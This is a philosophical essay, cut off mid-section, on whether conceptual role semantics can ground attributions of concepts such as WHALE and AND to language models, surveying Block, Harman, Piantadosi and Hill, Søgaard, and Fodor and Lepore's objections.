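# Can conceptual role semantics ground attributions of concepts to language models?

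## What conceptual role semantics says and what it would be applied to

Conceptual role semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind and language according to which a concept has its content because of the part it plays in thinking: what leads a thinker to it, what the thinker concludes from it and how it guides action. Philosophers developed these theories with people in mind, but since 2022 some philosophers and cognitive scientists have applied them to language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a user might ask a model whether whales can breathe under water, and the model might correctly answer that they can't, because whales are mammals, have lungs and must come up for air. The question is whether the model has the concept WHALE or only handles the word "whale" well.

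A concept, in this sense, is a constituent of thought that can recur in many thoughts. The concept WHALE, for example, is a constituent of the thought that whales breathe air, the thought that no whale is a fish, and the wish to see a whale. (Capitals mark concepts and quotation marks mark words.) A concept's content is what it is about, and this determines when someone applies the concept correctly. WHALE applies to a humpback and not to a whale shark, even if a particular thinker believes otherwise. Concepts and words do not correspond one to one. "Whale" and the French "baleine" express the same concept, and a single word-form can express more than one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the example of "bat", which can express a concept of a flying mammal or a concept of sports equipment.

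Having a concept means being able to think thoughts that contain it. Conceptual role theorists treat that ability as a competence, a readiness to make certain moves in thought. Fodor (2004), a persistent critic of their view, used "pragmatism" for the broader idea that having a concept is mostly knowing how to do something.

Handling the word "whale" takes less than having the concept. A long enough list of stored questions and answers would yield the sentence about lungs, and nobody would credit the list with a concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the concept would add an internal state that keeps track of the same thing under different descriptions. "Whale", "baleine", "the big sea mammals with blowholes" and "what Captain Ahab hunted for a living" would all lead the network to one state, which it would use in later processing.

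Conceptual role semantics does not try to explain consciousness. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defended conceptual roles as an account of thought but denied that they could explain experience. He conceded that this might commit him to saying that a creature could have all our beliefs and no feelings. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, reports a related argument by the computer scientist Anders Søgaard that consciousness can't be a condition of understanding language, because people understand a good deal of it unconsciously.

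Whether a model has concepts is a different question from whether its sentences mean anything. A field guide contains meaningful sentences about whales but has no concepts. Block called the meaning of marks on a page "inherited", because a reader has to supply it, and the meaning of at least some representations in the brain "autonomous". Several of the philosophers whom Millière and Buckner (2026) survey in *The Philosophy of Language Models* think that a model's words inherit meaning from the human text it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree, because they think that what a word means on an occasion depends on the speaker's intentions and that models have none of the right kind. They also deny that a model could acquire concepts from its training text, so the two disputes overlap. But someone could accept either view of the sentences and still want to know what goes on inside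 the model.

### From use to role

The theory's best-known precursor is Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". The remark is too broad as it stands, because hammers, "um" and "abracadabra" all have uses but no meaning, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* points out. Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher writing in the 1950s, narrowed the relevant use to inference. He also allowed for moves from perception into language, such as seeing a whale and saying so, and moves from language to action, such as hearing "whale ahead" and turning the wheel.

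Gilbert Harman then shifted the focus from public speech to thought. In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, Harman (1987) holds that words get their meanings from the concepts and thoughts they can express, thoughts get their contents from the concepts that make them up, and concepts get their contents from their role in a person's psychology, which includes relations to things in the world. He is concerned with the use of symbols in thinking, such as using numerals to add up a column, rather than in communication, such as telling someone the total. He notes that the slogan "meaning is use" should strictly be "content is use", because concepts have content, while words have meaning.

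A concept's conceptual role includes only those of its causes and effects that matter to inference, to decision and to the passage from perception to action. Block compares this selection to the way a cook thinks about herring, which have countless causes and effects, of which only the culinary ones matter to the cook. If cheerful thoughts improve a person's immunity, for example, that effect is not part of the thoughts' content. The role also includes what would have happened in other circumstances, so a person who has never encountered a whale can still have the concept, provided they would have the right thoughts if they encountered one.

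Conceptual role semantics is about what gives a thinker's words and thoughts any content at all. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, separates this project from the linguist's work of listing what expressions mean and how they combine. Part of the theory's appeal comes from terms that nobody can define one at a time. Students of Newtonian mechanics, for example, learn "force", "mass", "momentum" and "energy" together by solving problems with them, rather than from definitions in vocabulary they already know.

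### How to specify a role

Logical concepts are the easy case, and AND is the standard example. Two kinds of inference give its role:

- Introduction: from P and Q, taken together, infer P AND Q.
- Elimination: from P AND Q, infer P; from P AND Q, infer Q.

Any concept that joins two thoughts and obeys these rules is the concept of conjunction, whatever it looks like in the brain or in a circuit. A concept with different rules is a different concept. With OR, for example, a thinker may infer P OR Q from P alone, but may not infer P from P OR Q. Harman puts the rules in psychological terms. P and Q immediately imply P AND Q for a person if, roughly, that person is strongly disposed to accept P AND Q when they accept P and Q and consider the matter, unless they give up P or Q instead. He stresses that other factors can override this disposition. P and Q also have to stand for thoughts. Hattiangadi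 and Schoubye observe that an electronic AND gate has the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, but a gate does not think anything.

Ordinary concepts have looser roles. For VIXEN, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two inferences as a simplification, one from "x is a female fox" to "x is a vixen" and one from "x is a vixen" to "x is a mammal". *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) uses the example of POSTAGE STAMP, which has no such simple rule. Very roughly, a stamp is something a person pays for and attaches to a letter so that the post will deliver it. This role ties POSTAGE STAMP to PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY, but not to paper, gum or perforated edges, since a country could issue stamps of clear glass. When credit cards arrived, the change in PAYMENT carried over to POSTAGE STAMP, and everyone knew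 at once that they could buy stamps with a card.

The role of WHALE is probably looser still. A person who thinks something is a whale may infer that it breathes air, bears live young, and is not a fish. A helmsman who sees a spout on the horizon may conclude that a whale is there and so slow down. Nobody has a complete list of these connections, and theorists disagree about which ones belong on it.

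### Three choices within the family

Conceptual role theorists disagree about how far a concept's role extends. A short-arm role stops at the thinker's own inputs and outputs, which for a person means roughly at the skin, while a long-arm role also includes the things the thinker perceives and acts on. Block, whose terms these are, preferred short-arm roles and paired them with a separate account of reference, so that content has two factors, one in the head and one that connects the head to the world. Harman wanted a single factor, the long-arm role. On his version, part of what makes a concept RED is its involvement in seeing red things, and part of what makes a concept DANGER is its effect on what people do. For a chatbot, the short-arm role of WHALE would run from incoming text to outgoing text, and the long-arm role, if it has one, would have to include whales. On Block's version, even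 a perfect short-arm role would supply only one of the two factors.

Theorists also disagree about whether a conceptual role consists of what a thinker does or what the thinker ought to do. On the causal view, the role is a pattern of dispositions, including dispositions to reason badly. Block asked whether the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely, helps to fix what everyone means by "likely" if nearly everyone is prone to it. Inferentialism, which Robert Brandom has developed furthest, excludes such errors by counting only inferences that are correct by the norms of a practice. On this view, a sailor who concludes that whales have gills has the ordinary concept of a whale and has made a mistake in using it. But inferentialists must explain where the norms come from and what it would take for a machine to be subject to them.

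Conceptual role semantics must also specify which inferences help determine a concept. Suppose one person infers DANGEROUS from TIGER and another does not. Most people would say that they share a concept and disagree about tigers. It is less clear that they share a concept if one of them will not infer ANIMAL from TIGER. A theorist can include every inference (holism), which makes it doubtful that any two thinkers share a concept, or try to pick out a privileged few, such as those that a thinker finds compelling without further reasons or those that explain the rest of the concept's use. Block was inclined to give up the question of whether concepts are the same or different and to speak of degrees of similarity instead.

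Block concluded that conceptual role semantics is "more of a framework for a theory than an actual theory". This matters for language models because the same network could satisfy or fail the framework depending on how its details are filled in.

### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one position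 in the text.

In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier positions. The network compares a "query" vector for the current position with a "key" vector for each earlier position, then adds in the "value" vectors from those positions, weighted by how well their keys match the query. A multi-layer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

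In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) trace how a language model processes the text "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The perceptron layers there combine the two names into a state for the person and retrieve the associated fact that he plays basketball. Attention then moves this fact to the position of "plays", where the network predicts "basketball". States like the one for Jordan are the natural candidates for having a conceptual role, because earlier steps produce them and they influence later steps.

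The weights come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes a large body of text and at each position assigns a probability to each possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and nobody enters rules about particular subjects, such as whales. In later stages, developers train the network on sample conversations and human rankings of its replies, and more recently on problems whose answers a program can check.

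Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing more than predict tokens. The inference mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the network does. Conceptual role theorists have a particular reason to avoid it, because roles belong to the states of the trained network, and the training objective leaves open what those states are.

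Current chatbots also do more than continue text. Many accept images, which another component converts into vectors that the same layers process. Many also use tools. The network writes a search query or code, a surrounding program runs it, and the result comes back as more input. Millière and Buckner object that Block's roles had to mediate between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, and that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. This objection is strongest against a network that receives and emits only text, since a system that takes in photographs and edits files has something closer to sensory input and behavioural output.

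### Which thing would have the concept

"The model" can refer to at least three things, and each could be the bearer of WHALE.

One candidate is the trained network, meaning the fixed calculation with its weights. It stays the same from one conversation to the next, so it is convenient to study. But it behaves very differently in different contexts, and Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers, for this reason among others, declines to identify it with the individual that users talk to. This variation looks like a bigger problem for attributing beliefs than for attributing concepts. Two people who disagree about whether whales are fish can both have the concept WHALE, since otherwise they could hardly be disagreeing about whales. Similarly, a network that supports both opinions in different conversations might still have one concept, at least if not every inference helps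 determine which concept it is.

Another candidate is the character in the chat. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes a language model as the core component of a conversational agent, and the model can role-play many characters. If it gives the textbook answer that whales are mammals and is then asked to speak as a whaler from 1800, the character may insist that whales are fish, while the network still has whatever produced the first answer. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes the user's conversational partner to be a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation.

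The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to be a thinker, because little more than the transcript connects one step of the calculation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention connects the steps far more richly. In Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, the calculation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. Birch could answer that the transcript and the weights are enough to recompute all of it. Still, an inference needs something to carry the premise to the conclusion, and attention does that within a conversation.

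The last candidate is the deployed system, which includes the network, its instructions, its stored notes, its search engine and perhaps a camera. Conceptual role semantics gives no principled reason to consider only the network. Block makes the same point about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. If roles are what matter, the man's ignorance doesn't show that there is no understanding, because the understanding would belong to the whole system that he is part of. By the same reasoning, a system that looks up whales in an encyclopedia and acts on what it finds might have a concept that its network lacks.

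Evidence about one bearer of concepts does not automatically apply to another. A model's activations are evidence about the network. A mistake about whales in a single chat may be evidence that the character lacks the concept of a whale, even if the network has it. A correct answer that came from a search may count only in favor of the system having the concept.

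## The case that internal role is enough

The best-known argument that internal roles are enough to give a language model meanings comes from Piantadosi and Hill (2022). They were responding to critics who held that a network can't get meanings from text alone, because nothing connects its words to objects. The critics imagined an octopus that learns to converse by tapping into an undersea cable but could never pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the critics assume without showing that a word's meaning depends on its referent, the thing it stands for. Their own claim is about the trained network, not the character in a chat or a system with a search engine.

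### Meaning without referents

Some meaningful words, such as "justice" and "wit", have no referent that anyone could point to. People can also form concepts of things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that couldn't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. They can reason about such things too. For example, Piantadosi and Hill suggest that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio.

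These examples are not equally strong. The concept of an aphid-sized accordion combines concepts that have referents, so someone who thinks meaning comes from reference can say the combined concept gets its meaning from aphids and accordions. JUSTICE is harder to explain that way. Piantadosi and Hill also use Gottlob Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star, which people once thought were two different things, although both are Venus. If one planet can correspond to two concepts, reference can't be all there is to content, though it could still be part of it.

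Piantadosi and Hill use the postage stamp as their main example because stamps are ordinary physical objects that people can point to. But a stamp could be microscopic, larger than a house (for very large packages), or a radio tag inside the envelope, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has considered all of these cases, so they conclude that reference can't determine the concept.

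That conclusion is a little too quick, because a word can refer to things its users have never encountered, as "whale" applies to whales that no one has seen. But the example does show that neither a list of known stamps nor a picture of a typical one determines whether the ants' pheromones count as stamps. The role of POSTAGE STAMP, meaning its relations to PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY, is a good candidate for what does. Piantadosi and Hill think a person can work out a concept's reference because the concept has the right relations to others.

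Their next example is the terms of Newtonian mechanics, which students learn together. The equation f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) relates three such terms without defining any of them. Most people can say little about what forces or masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning. The equation can't be the whole of FORCE's role, though, because Ohm's law, V = IR, has the same form. FORCE needs further connections, for example to pushing and to weight, to differ from VOLTAGE.

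Relations among concepts can even affect which categories make sense. The category "prime numbers or apples" seems absurd until someone mentions Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm, and calls it "topics of conversation with Wilma". This explanation leaves the category's members the same and changes only how they connect to the listener's other knowledge.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that what a system means depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Therefore, nobody can tell from a network's architecture, training data or training objective alone whether it has meanings. Critics who infer from next-word training that a model means nothing commit a version of the redescription fallacy. It would be just as wrong to infer that a model has concepts from the amount of text it was trained on.

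Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, imagines looking inside an alien's computer and finding the bit pattern 11010. On a five-bit machine, this pattern would represent −6 in the scheme that nearly all modern computers use for negative numbers, −5 in another workable scheme, and 26 if the machine had no negative numbers. To find out which number the pattern represents, an observer has to see what the machine does with it when adding and negating.

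### Learning roles from text

If meaning lies in internal relations, a network needs a way to acquire the right ones. Piantadosi and Hill think it can get them from text, because text is produced by human thinking. People write "she put a stamp on the letter and posted it" because of how their concepts of stamps, letters and posting connect. A learner could therefore work backward from the sentences to the connections, as physicists can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements.

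One objection is that text records very little of what goes on in a mind. Piantadosi and Hill answer with an analogy to dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. Embedding theorems show that a record of a single quantity is sometimes enough to recover the geometry of a system with many dimensions.

A pendulum's state at any moment consists of two numbers, its angle and its velocity. Someone who records only the angle, at short regular intervals, can still estimate the velocity, because two successive readings show how far the pendulum has moved. If they plot each reading against the next, the points trace a stretched version of the loop that the pendulum follows through its true states. More generally, Floris Takens proved in 1981 that for a system whose states form a smooth space of m dimensions, 2m + 1 successive readings of a typical quantity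 are enough to reconstruct that space, up to smooth stretching and bending.

The theorem does not apply to text because it requires one system that follows one fixed rule, and measurements that depend only on the system's state. A training corpus has millions of authors, whose thoughts change because of events that never enter the text, and who leave out what they expect readers to know. The theorem also shows only that the information is there to recover, so next-token training might still fail to recover it.

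Even a perfect reconstruction would not identify the system, because an electrical circuit that oscillates just as the pendulum swings would yield the same loop. This is a problem if a thought about pendulums has to involve pendulums, but not if the pattern is the content. Piantadosi and Hill draw a weaker conclusion from the analogy. They say it shows, at the least, that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could infer from text.

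They also give an example of a network that did infer something hidden. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, trained on the structures of single proteins and never received a zinc ion as input. Yet it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where a zinc ion would sit. The ions had affected the structures in the training data, and the network learned to account for that effect. This is good evidence that a network can learn about a cause missing from its data, but it is not evidence that human concepts are among the causes a language model learns about.

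### How a medium without logic can host AND

It is also puzzling how a network could acquire a concept like AND, because logical concepts seem to be prerequisites for learning anything, and nobody programs them into a network's weights. Piantadosi and Hill draw their answer from Church encoding, which builds one system inside another by making the parts of the second interact as the parts of the first do.

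Church worked in the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function. The expression λx.x is the function that takes an input x and returns it. To apply a function to an input, one writes the input after it and substitutes it for the variable. There are no numbers or truth values to begin with, but *Towards a Neural Lambda Calculus* (2023) notes that functions alone can encode both. The standard encoding of TRUE, FALSE and AND is:

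- TRUE = λx.λy.x, which takes two inputs and returns the first.
- FALSE = λx.λy.y, which takes two inputs and returns the second.
- AND = λp.λq.p q p, which takes p and q, and then applies p to the two inputs q and p.

Applying AND to TRUE and FALSE gives:

```
AND TRUE FALSE
= (λp.λq.p q p) TRUE FALSE    definition of AND
→ (λq.TRUE q TRUE) FALSE      TRUE replaces p
→ TRUE FALSE TRUE             FALSE replaces q
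= (λx.λy.x) FALSE TRUE        definition of the first TRUE
→ (λy.FALSE) TRUE             FALSE replaces x
→ FALSE                       there is no y to replace
```

Applying it to TRUE and TRUE gives:

```
AND TRUE TRUE
= (λp.λq.p q p) TRUE TRUE
→ (λq.TRUE q TRUE) TRUE
→ TRUE TRUE TRUE
= (λx.λy.x) TRUE TRUE
→ (λy.TRUE) TRUE
→ TRUE
```

The remaining cases work the same way. If p is FALSE, it returns its second input, which is p itself, so the result is FALSE whatever q is. The result is therefore TRUE exactly when both inputs are TRUE, as the rules for conjunction require. The calculation only substituted inputs for variables and used no rule about truth. The role of AND comes from how the three functions act on each other.

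None of the three has its meaning on its own. Suppose someone swaps the labels, so that λx.λy.y counts as TRUE and λx.λy.x as FALSE. The function λp.λq.p q p then returns TRUE if either input is TRUE, which makes it OR. Piantadosi uses a version in which FALSE is the function that returns the first of its two inputs, which textbooks call TRUE. A role theorist would expect this, but it also means that these three functions alone don't determine whether the system contains AND or OR. A larger role might, for example if the thinker accepts and acts on whatever has the value TRUE.

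Piantadosi also showed how a learner could find such encodings. His medium has two basic operations, K and S. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, applies the first and the second each to the third, and applies the first result to the second. A program receives a few facts, such as "the successor of winter is spring", whose words are arbitrary labels. It then tries combinations of K and S for each label, shorter ones first, and keeps those that reproduce all the facts. For example, if SUCCESSOR = K S, WINTER = K and SPRING = S, then applying SUCCESSOR to WINTER gives K S K, which reduces to S, or SPRING. Adding more facts rules out most assignments.

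Some of the encodings went beyond the facts supplied. The program needed only three facts about which number word follows which to find a successor function that produces new numbers indefinitely. In a test about magnets, the program received facts about how two positive and two negative items attract or repel each other, without being told which were which. Piantadosi then added only that a new item x attracts one of the negatives. The program gave x the same encoding as the positives and so predicted all its other interactions. Piantadosi denies that a symbol gets any content from being looked up, as when a database stores that spring follows winter and returns it on request. He wants states that act on one another to produce answers that were never stored.

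This learner is very different from a language model, which receives text rather than clean, explicit facts and learns by gradually adjusting weights rather than by searching exhaustively. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, adds that Piantadosi's method recomputes its encodings for each domain and can't reuse them. This is a limitation in a theory of concepts, because a concept has to recur in many thoughts. For example, POSTAGE STAMP is useful partly because it draws on the same concept of payment as RENT.

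A neural network can easily implement the role of AND. If 1 stands for TRUE and 0 for FALSE, a single unit can do it by computing p + q − 1 from inputs p and q and replacing any negative result with 0. It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Piantadosi and Hill propose that training shapes a network's internal dynamics until they encode the roles of a whole domain. The example shows that a network can encode a role, but not that training produces such roles in language models, or that a system with the role of AND thereby thinks a conjunction. An electronic AND gate has that role too, but presumably doesn't think conjunctions.

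### What the argument concedes

Piantadosi and Hill think that meaning comes in degrees, and they do not claim that language models have human concepts in full. For example, people had the concept WATER long before they knew that water is H₂O. The discovery connected the concept to HYDROGEN and OXYGEN and even led people to revise what they counted as water, but the concept was already meaningful. Piantadosi and Hill see no reason to treat a system with only one kind of input differently. More senses would enrich its concepts, but those concepts would already have some meaning without them.

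On this view, there is no simple yes-or-no answer to whether a text-only model has WHALE, because the model may have the connections to mammals, lungs, krill and harpoons but lack those to how a whale looks or sounds. The view also sets no minimum number of connections, so a system with very few would presumably have a very small amount of meaning, which critics may find too generous.

Piantadosi and Hill leave room for reference, which they call "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's full conceptual role. In their view, it matters for some concepts and not for others, as color does. They also allow that agency and a perceptual environment like ours may be needed for the most human-like understanding. Their position is therefore slightly weaker than the claim that internal role is always enough, because a model without reference would lack part of any concept for which reference matters.

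Piantadosi and Hill accept that models have other shortcomings too, partly on the basis of Lake and Murphy's *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*. Lake and Murphy judged the models of the time fairly good at capturing which words people find similar but poor in many other respects, including reference, inference, consistent abstract reasoning and combining concepts reliably. Piantadosi and Hill add that models lacked knowledge of the goals and desires that lead people to say things. These assessments describe models from 2022 or earlier, but they show what Piantadosi and Hill thought a fuller conceptual role would include.

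Piantadosi and Hill concede less to critics who said that models mean nothing by their words because they intend nothing. They reply that an utterance is intentional in one sense if it comes from an internal representation of its meaning, and that a model with conceptual roles meets this condition. In another sense, an intentional utterance requires planning what it will achieve, and they think large models probably do this implicitly, though less well than people. The first reply works only if they are right that conceptual roles give a model's internal states some content.

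### Søgaard's stronger claim

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as optional, but Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that models can get a form of it from text. He claims that the geometry of their representations, meaning the distances and directions between word vectors, closely resembles that of models of other languages, image models, measurements of brain activity and representations of physical space.

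The resemblance is between whole arrangements, not between a single vector and the thing its word names. The position of the vector for "dog" relative to those for "wolf", "cat" and "lamp" may correspond to the position of dogs relative to wolves, cats and lamps in an image model. If the two arrangements are similar enough, a program can align them and match words to images. It can sometimes do this without any matched examples, provided that the arrangement is irregular. The corners of a square fit onto a copy of themselves in eight ways, but four points with six different distances between them fit in only one.

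Søgaard's main evidence is that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from separately trained models in this way, with no translations to start from. He argues that this would have been impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words in the same language. More recently, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gathered results on text, speech, images and neural recordings, and found that simple linear maps can closely align these separate spaces.

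These results make it much harder to claim that text contains no information about how the world is arranged. But the map goes from one set of representations to another, so Søgaard distinguishes "weak" reference, to a representation of the world, from "strong" reference, to the world itself, and claims evidence only for the weak kind. He also admits that the correspondences are "homomorphisms at best", meaning they preserve some of the structure but may merge distinct things.

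It also matters whether the model itself uses the map. In these studies researchers usually fit the map themselves, and a model's geometry could match an image model's without the model ever using the match. Søgaard replies that models rely on the relations between their vectors when they draw inferences, and that models whose geometry corresponds better to other languages or to knowledge bases tend to perform better. This is suggestive, but better training could improve both the geometry and the performance without one explaining the other.

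Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue in *Why machines do not understand* that Søgaard, in his earlier work, overlooks the difference between language as people use it and the inert strings of symbols on a hard drive. "Inert strings" is a fair description of a training corpus, but it is less clear that it describes a running network, whose states produce further states. Havlík reports that Søgaard still regards pointing at things as a crucial part of understanding language.

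Søgaard's 2025 paper also sorts the debate into five positions. He separates inferential semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another, from referential semantics, which concerns what they are about:

- Models have only syntax. Søgaard places John Searle here, along with Landgrebe and Smith.
- Models have inferential semantics but no referential semantics. This is where he places Piantadosi and Hill.
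- Models have both, and their reference comes from a structural similarity between their representations and the world. Søgaard defended this view before 2025.
- Models have both, and their reference comes from the chain of speakers and writers who passed the words on to them.
- Models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots can acquire reference, because they learn from human feedback.

The placement of Piantadosi and Hill is not quite right, since they allow reference to be part of a role and think the right relations help determine that reference. Søgaard now favors a sixth position, on which both structural similarity and chains of communication can supply reference. Color words might depend mostly on structural similarity, and proper names mostly on chains of communication.

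Søgaard rejects the chatbot view by imagining a network that already handles dialogue so well that training on human feedback changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot would be identical to the original network, yet on the chatbot view only the chatbot and copies made from it would understand language. Søgaard finds this absurd, but someone who thinks that history matters to meaning could accept it, just as two identical banknotes can differ because only one came from the mint.

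He also thinks that saying models have only syntax comes close, in practice, to granting them inferential semantics. His test for inferential semantics is whether a model has learned a "world model", which he defines as a broad network of concepts linked by recognizable relations, such as that a car is a kind of vehicle. By this definition, a database such as Wikidata can be a world model. This is a weaker requirement than Piantadosi's, because a database does nothing with its links until another program queries it.

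### Roles or co-occurrence

The argument depends on the premise that models learn roles from text, and not merely which words tend to occur together. Piantadosi and Hill treat this as an empirical question and claim only a partial, promising "yes". Their evidence was that similarities between models' vectors increasingly matched human judgments, and that models could continue stories, answer questions and work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. By 2025, Søgaard credited models with matching or exceeding human performance at judging what follows from a text, recognizing synonyms and drawing analogies.

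Similarity between vectors is weak evidence for roles. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences, so their vectors may be close, even though being hot rules out being cold. "Whale" often appears near "Ahab", but nobody infers one from the other. Roles also have a direction, which co-occurrence lacks. If something is a vixen, it is female, but not the other way round.

Success at tasks is better evidence, but it doesn't establish the premise either. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a model has acquired part of the role of POSTAGE STAMP once it assigns a high probability to stamps being "affixed" to "letters" so that they can be "delivered". It might do so because it has learned how postage works, or because those words often occur together. Søgaard argues that models have too little memory to store their training text, so they have to predict it, and that this requires a model of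 the world. But a table of which words occur together also takes up less space than the text, and it allows some fairly good predictions.

One of Søgaard's examples, which he uses for a different purpose, shows the difference. Two networks train on the same text, and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the connection between slamming and doors, and the other on a chance association between Benny and doors, so only the first has learned anything about the role of SLAM.

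## The case that role alone fixes no content

Even if language models have learned how concepts connect, and not merely which words tend to occur together, some philosophers would deny that this gives them concepts. They think a conceptual role can't settle what a state is about, in a network or a brain. Most of their arguments are older than language models. If those that apply to brains too succeed, people must get their concepts from something other than roles, and it is an open question whether models have that as well.

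### Which inferences count

The most familiar worry is about holism, the view that every inference involving a concept helps fix its content. *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (Block 1993) illustrates the problem with rattling snakes. Suppose Ann infers DANGEROUS from RATTLING SNAKE and Ben does not. For a holist, this difference affects the roles of RATTLING, SNAKE and DANGEROUS, so Ann and Ben share none of the three concepts. If Ann then says that rattling snakes are dangerous and Ben says they aren't, they are not disagreeing, because they mean different things. Ann can't change her mind about the snakes either, since the thought she later rejects would not be the one she used to accept.

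Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, add that if holism were true, no two people would share a belief and translation would be impossible. Fodor argues in *Having Concepts* that even simple arguments would go wrong. Someone who reasons "if it's a whale, it's a mammal; it's a whale; so it's a mammal" gains a new belief. That belief changes the concepts in the premises, so the argument depends on an ambiguity. Holism would also mean that no language model shares a concept with any person, but this problem would not be specific to models.

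The obvious way out is to count only some inferences. The traditional candidates are analytic inferences, which are valid purely because of what the words mean, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried". But in the 1950s W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled line between these and inferences that depend on facts about the world. Quine asked how anyone could tell which inferences are analytic. Fodor thinks the deeper problem is that nobody knows what would make an inference analytic. UNMARRIED might be a part of BACHELOR, but he sees no independent reason to think that BACHELOR has parts. Somebody might instead have stipulated the connection, but then he asks who did so and when.

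Block points out that analytic inferences wouldn't be enough to fix content anyway. Cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. The two sets of truths have the same pattern if you blank out the nouns, so they can't explain how CAT differs from DOG. Adding that cats are feline and dogs are canine only raises the question of how FELINE differs from CANINE. A theorist could add what the animals look like, but would then struggle to justify leaving out that dogs bark. So a language model could respect every dictionary definition of "cat" without this making its concept CAT rather than DOG.

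In *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, Boghossian (1993) replies that the inferences that determine a concept need not be analytic. Perhaps nobody can mean dog by "dog" unless they are prepared to infer "animal" from it. They must then treat the inference as valid, but that doesn't make it valid, let alone valid because of its meaning. Boghossian also argues that his opponents, Fodor and Lepore, can't reject analyticity altogether, because they believe there are facts about what words mean. If there are, there are presumably also facts about whether two words mean the same, and when they do, the inference from one to the other is valid because of meaning.

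They responded that Quine had also ruled out inferences that a person must accept to mean what they do. Boghossian objected that this begs the question, because conceptual role semantics is the view that there are such inferences. His objection seems right, but it doesn't solve the practical problem of saying which inferences these are for ordinary words, and he admits that no one has come close to doing so.

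For AND, at least, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke has a detailed proposal. He holds that a thinker has AND if they find its introduction and elimination steps "primitively compelling", and do so because of the steps' form. Fodor suspects that this is circular. Someone might accept the steps as a reflex or because of a rare disease, and this wouldn't show that they had the concept. They have to accept P AND Q because they believe that P and Q are both true, and Fodor thinks that only someone who already has AND can have that reason. He also doesn't think the mention of form helps, because recognizing the logical form of "P and Q" also takes AND, and its grammatical form doesn't make any inference valid.

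A role theorist can answer that the most basic steps in reasoning don't rest on further reasons, which is presumably the point of "primitively". But the theorist must then explain how a thinker differs from a patient with conjunctivitis, or from a program that turns "P and Q" into "P" by matching word patterns. The best candidate is probably what the thinker can do with the result, such as use it as a premise about something else or act on it.

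If only some inferences fix a concept's content, then comparing a model's concept with ours means checking whether the model makes those inferences, whatever else it believes. This works for AND, but nobody has a list of the inferences that fix WHALE. Whalers who thought that whales were fish surely had the concept without inferring MAMMAL from it, so a researcher who tests for that inference may be testing knowledge of zoology instead.

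The other way to avoid the consequences of holism is to replace sameness of concepts with similarity. Ann and Ben would then have very similar concepts of a snake, and a model might have a similar one too. Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity is any easier to define than sameness. One difficulty is that if a model's concept of a whale resembles ours because both connect to MAMMAL, we must already know which of the model's states is MAMMAL. The natural solution is to match all the concepts at once, as researchers do when they align the word vectors of two languages. But the roles of CAT and DOG are also similar, so a high similarity score isn't enough. The model's CAT would have to be closer to our CAT than to our DOG or FOX, and the theory would still have to specify how close it must be.

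### Brown cows

Fodor and Lepore also argue that contents are compositional but roles are not. If contents are compositional, the content of a complex expression depends only on the contents of its parts and how they fit together. This explains how someone who knows "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow" on first hearing it. It also explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Lepore therefore treat compositionality as "non-negotiable".

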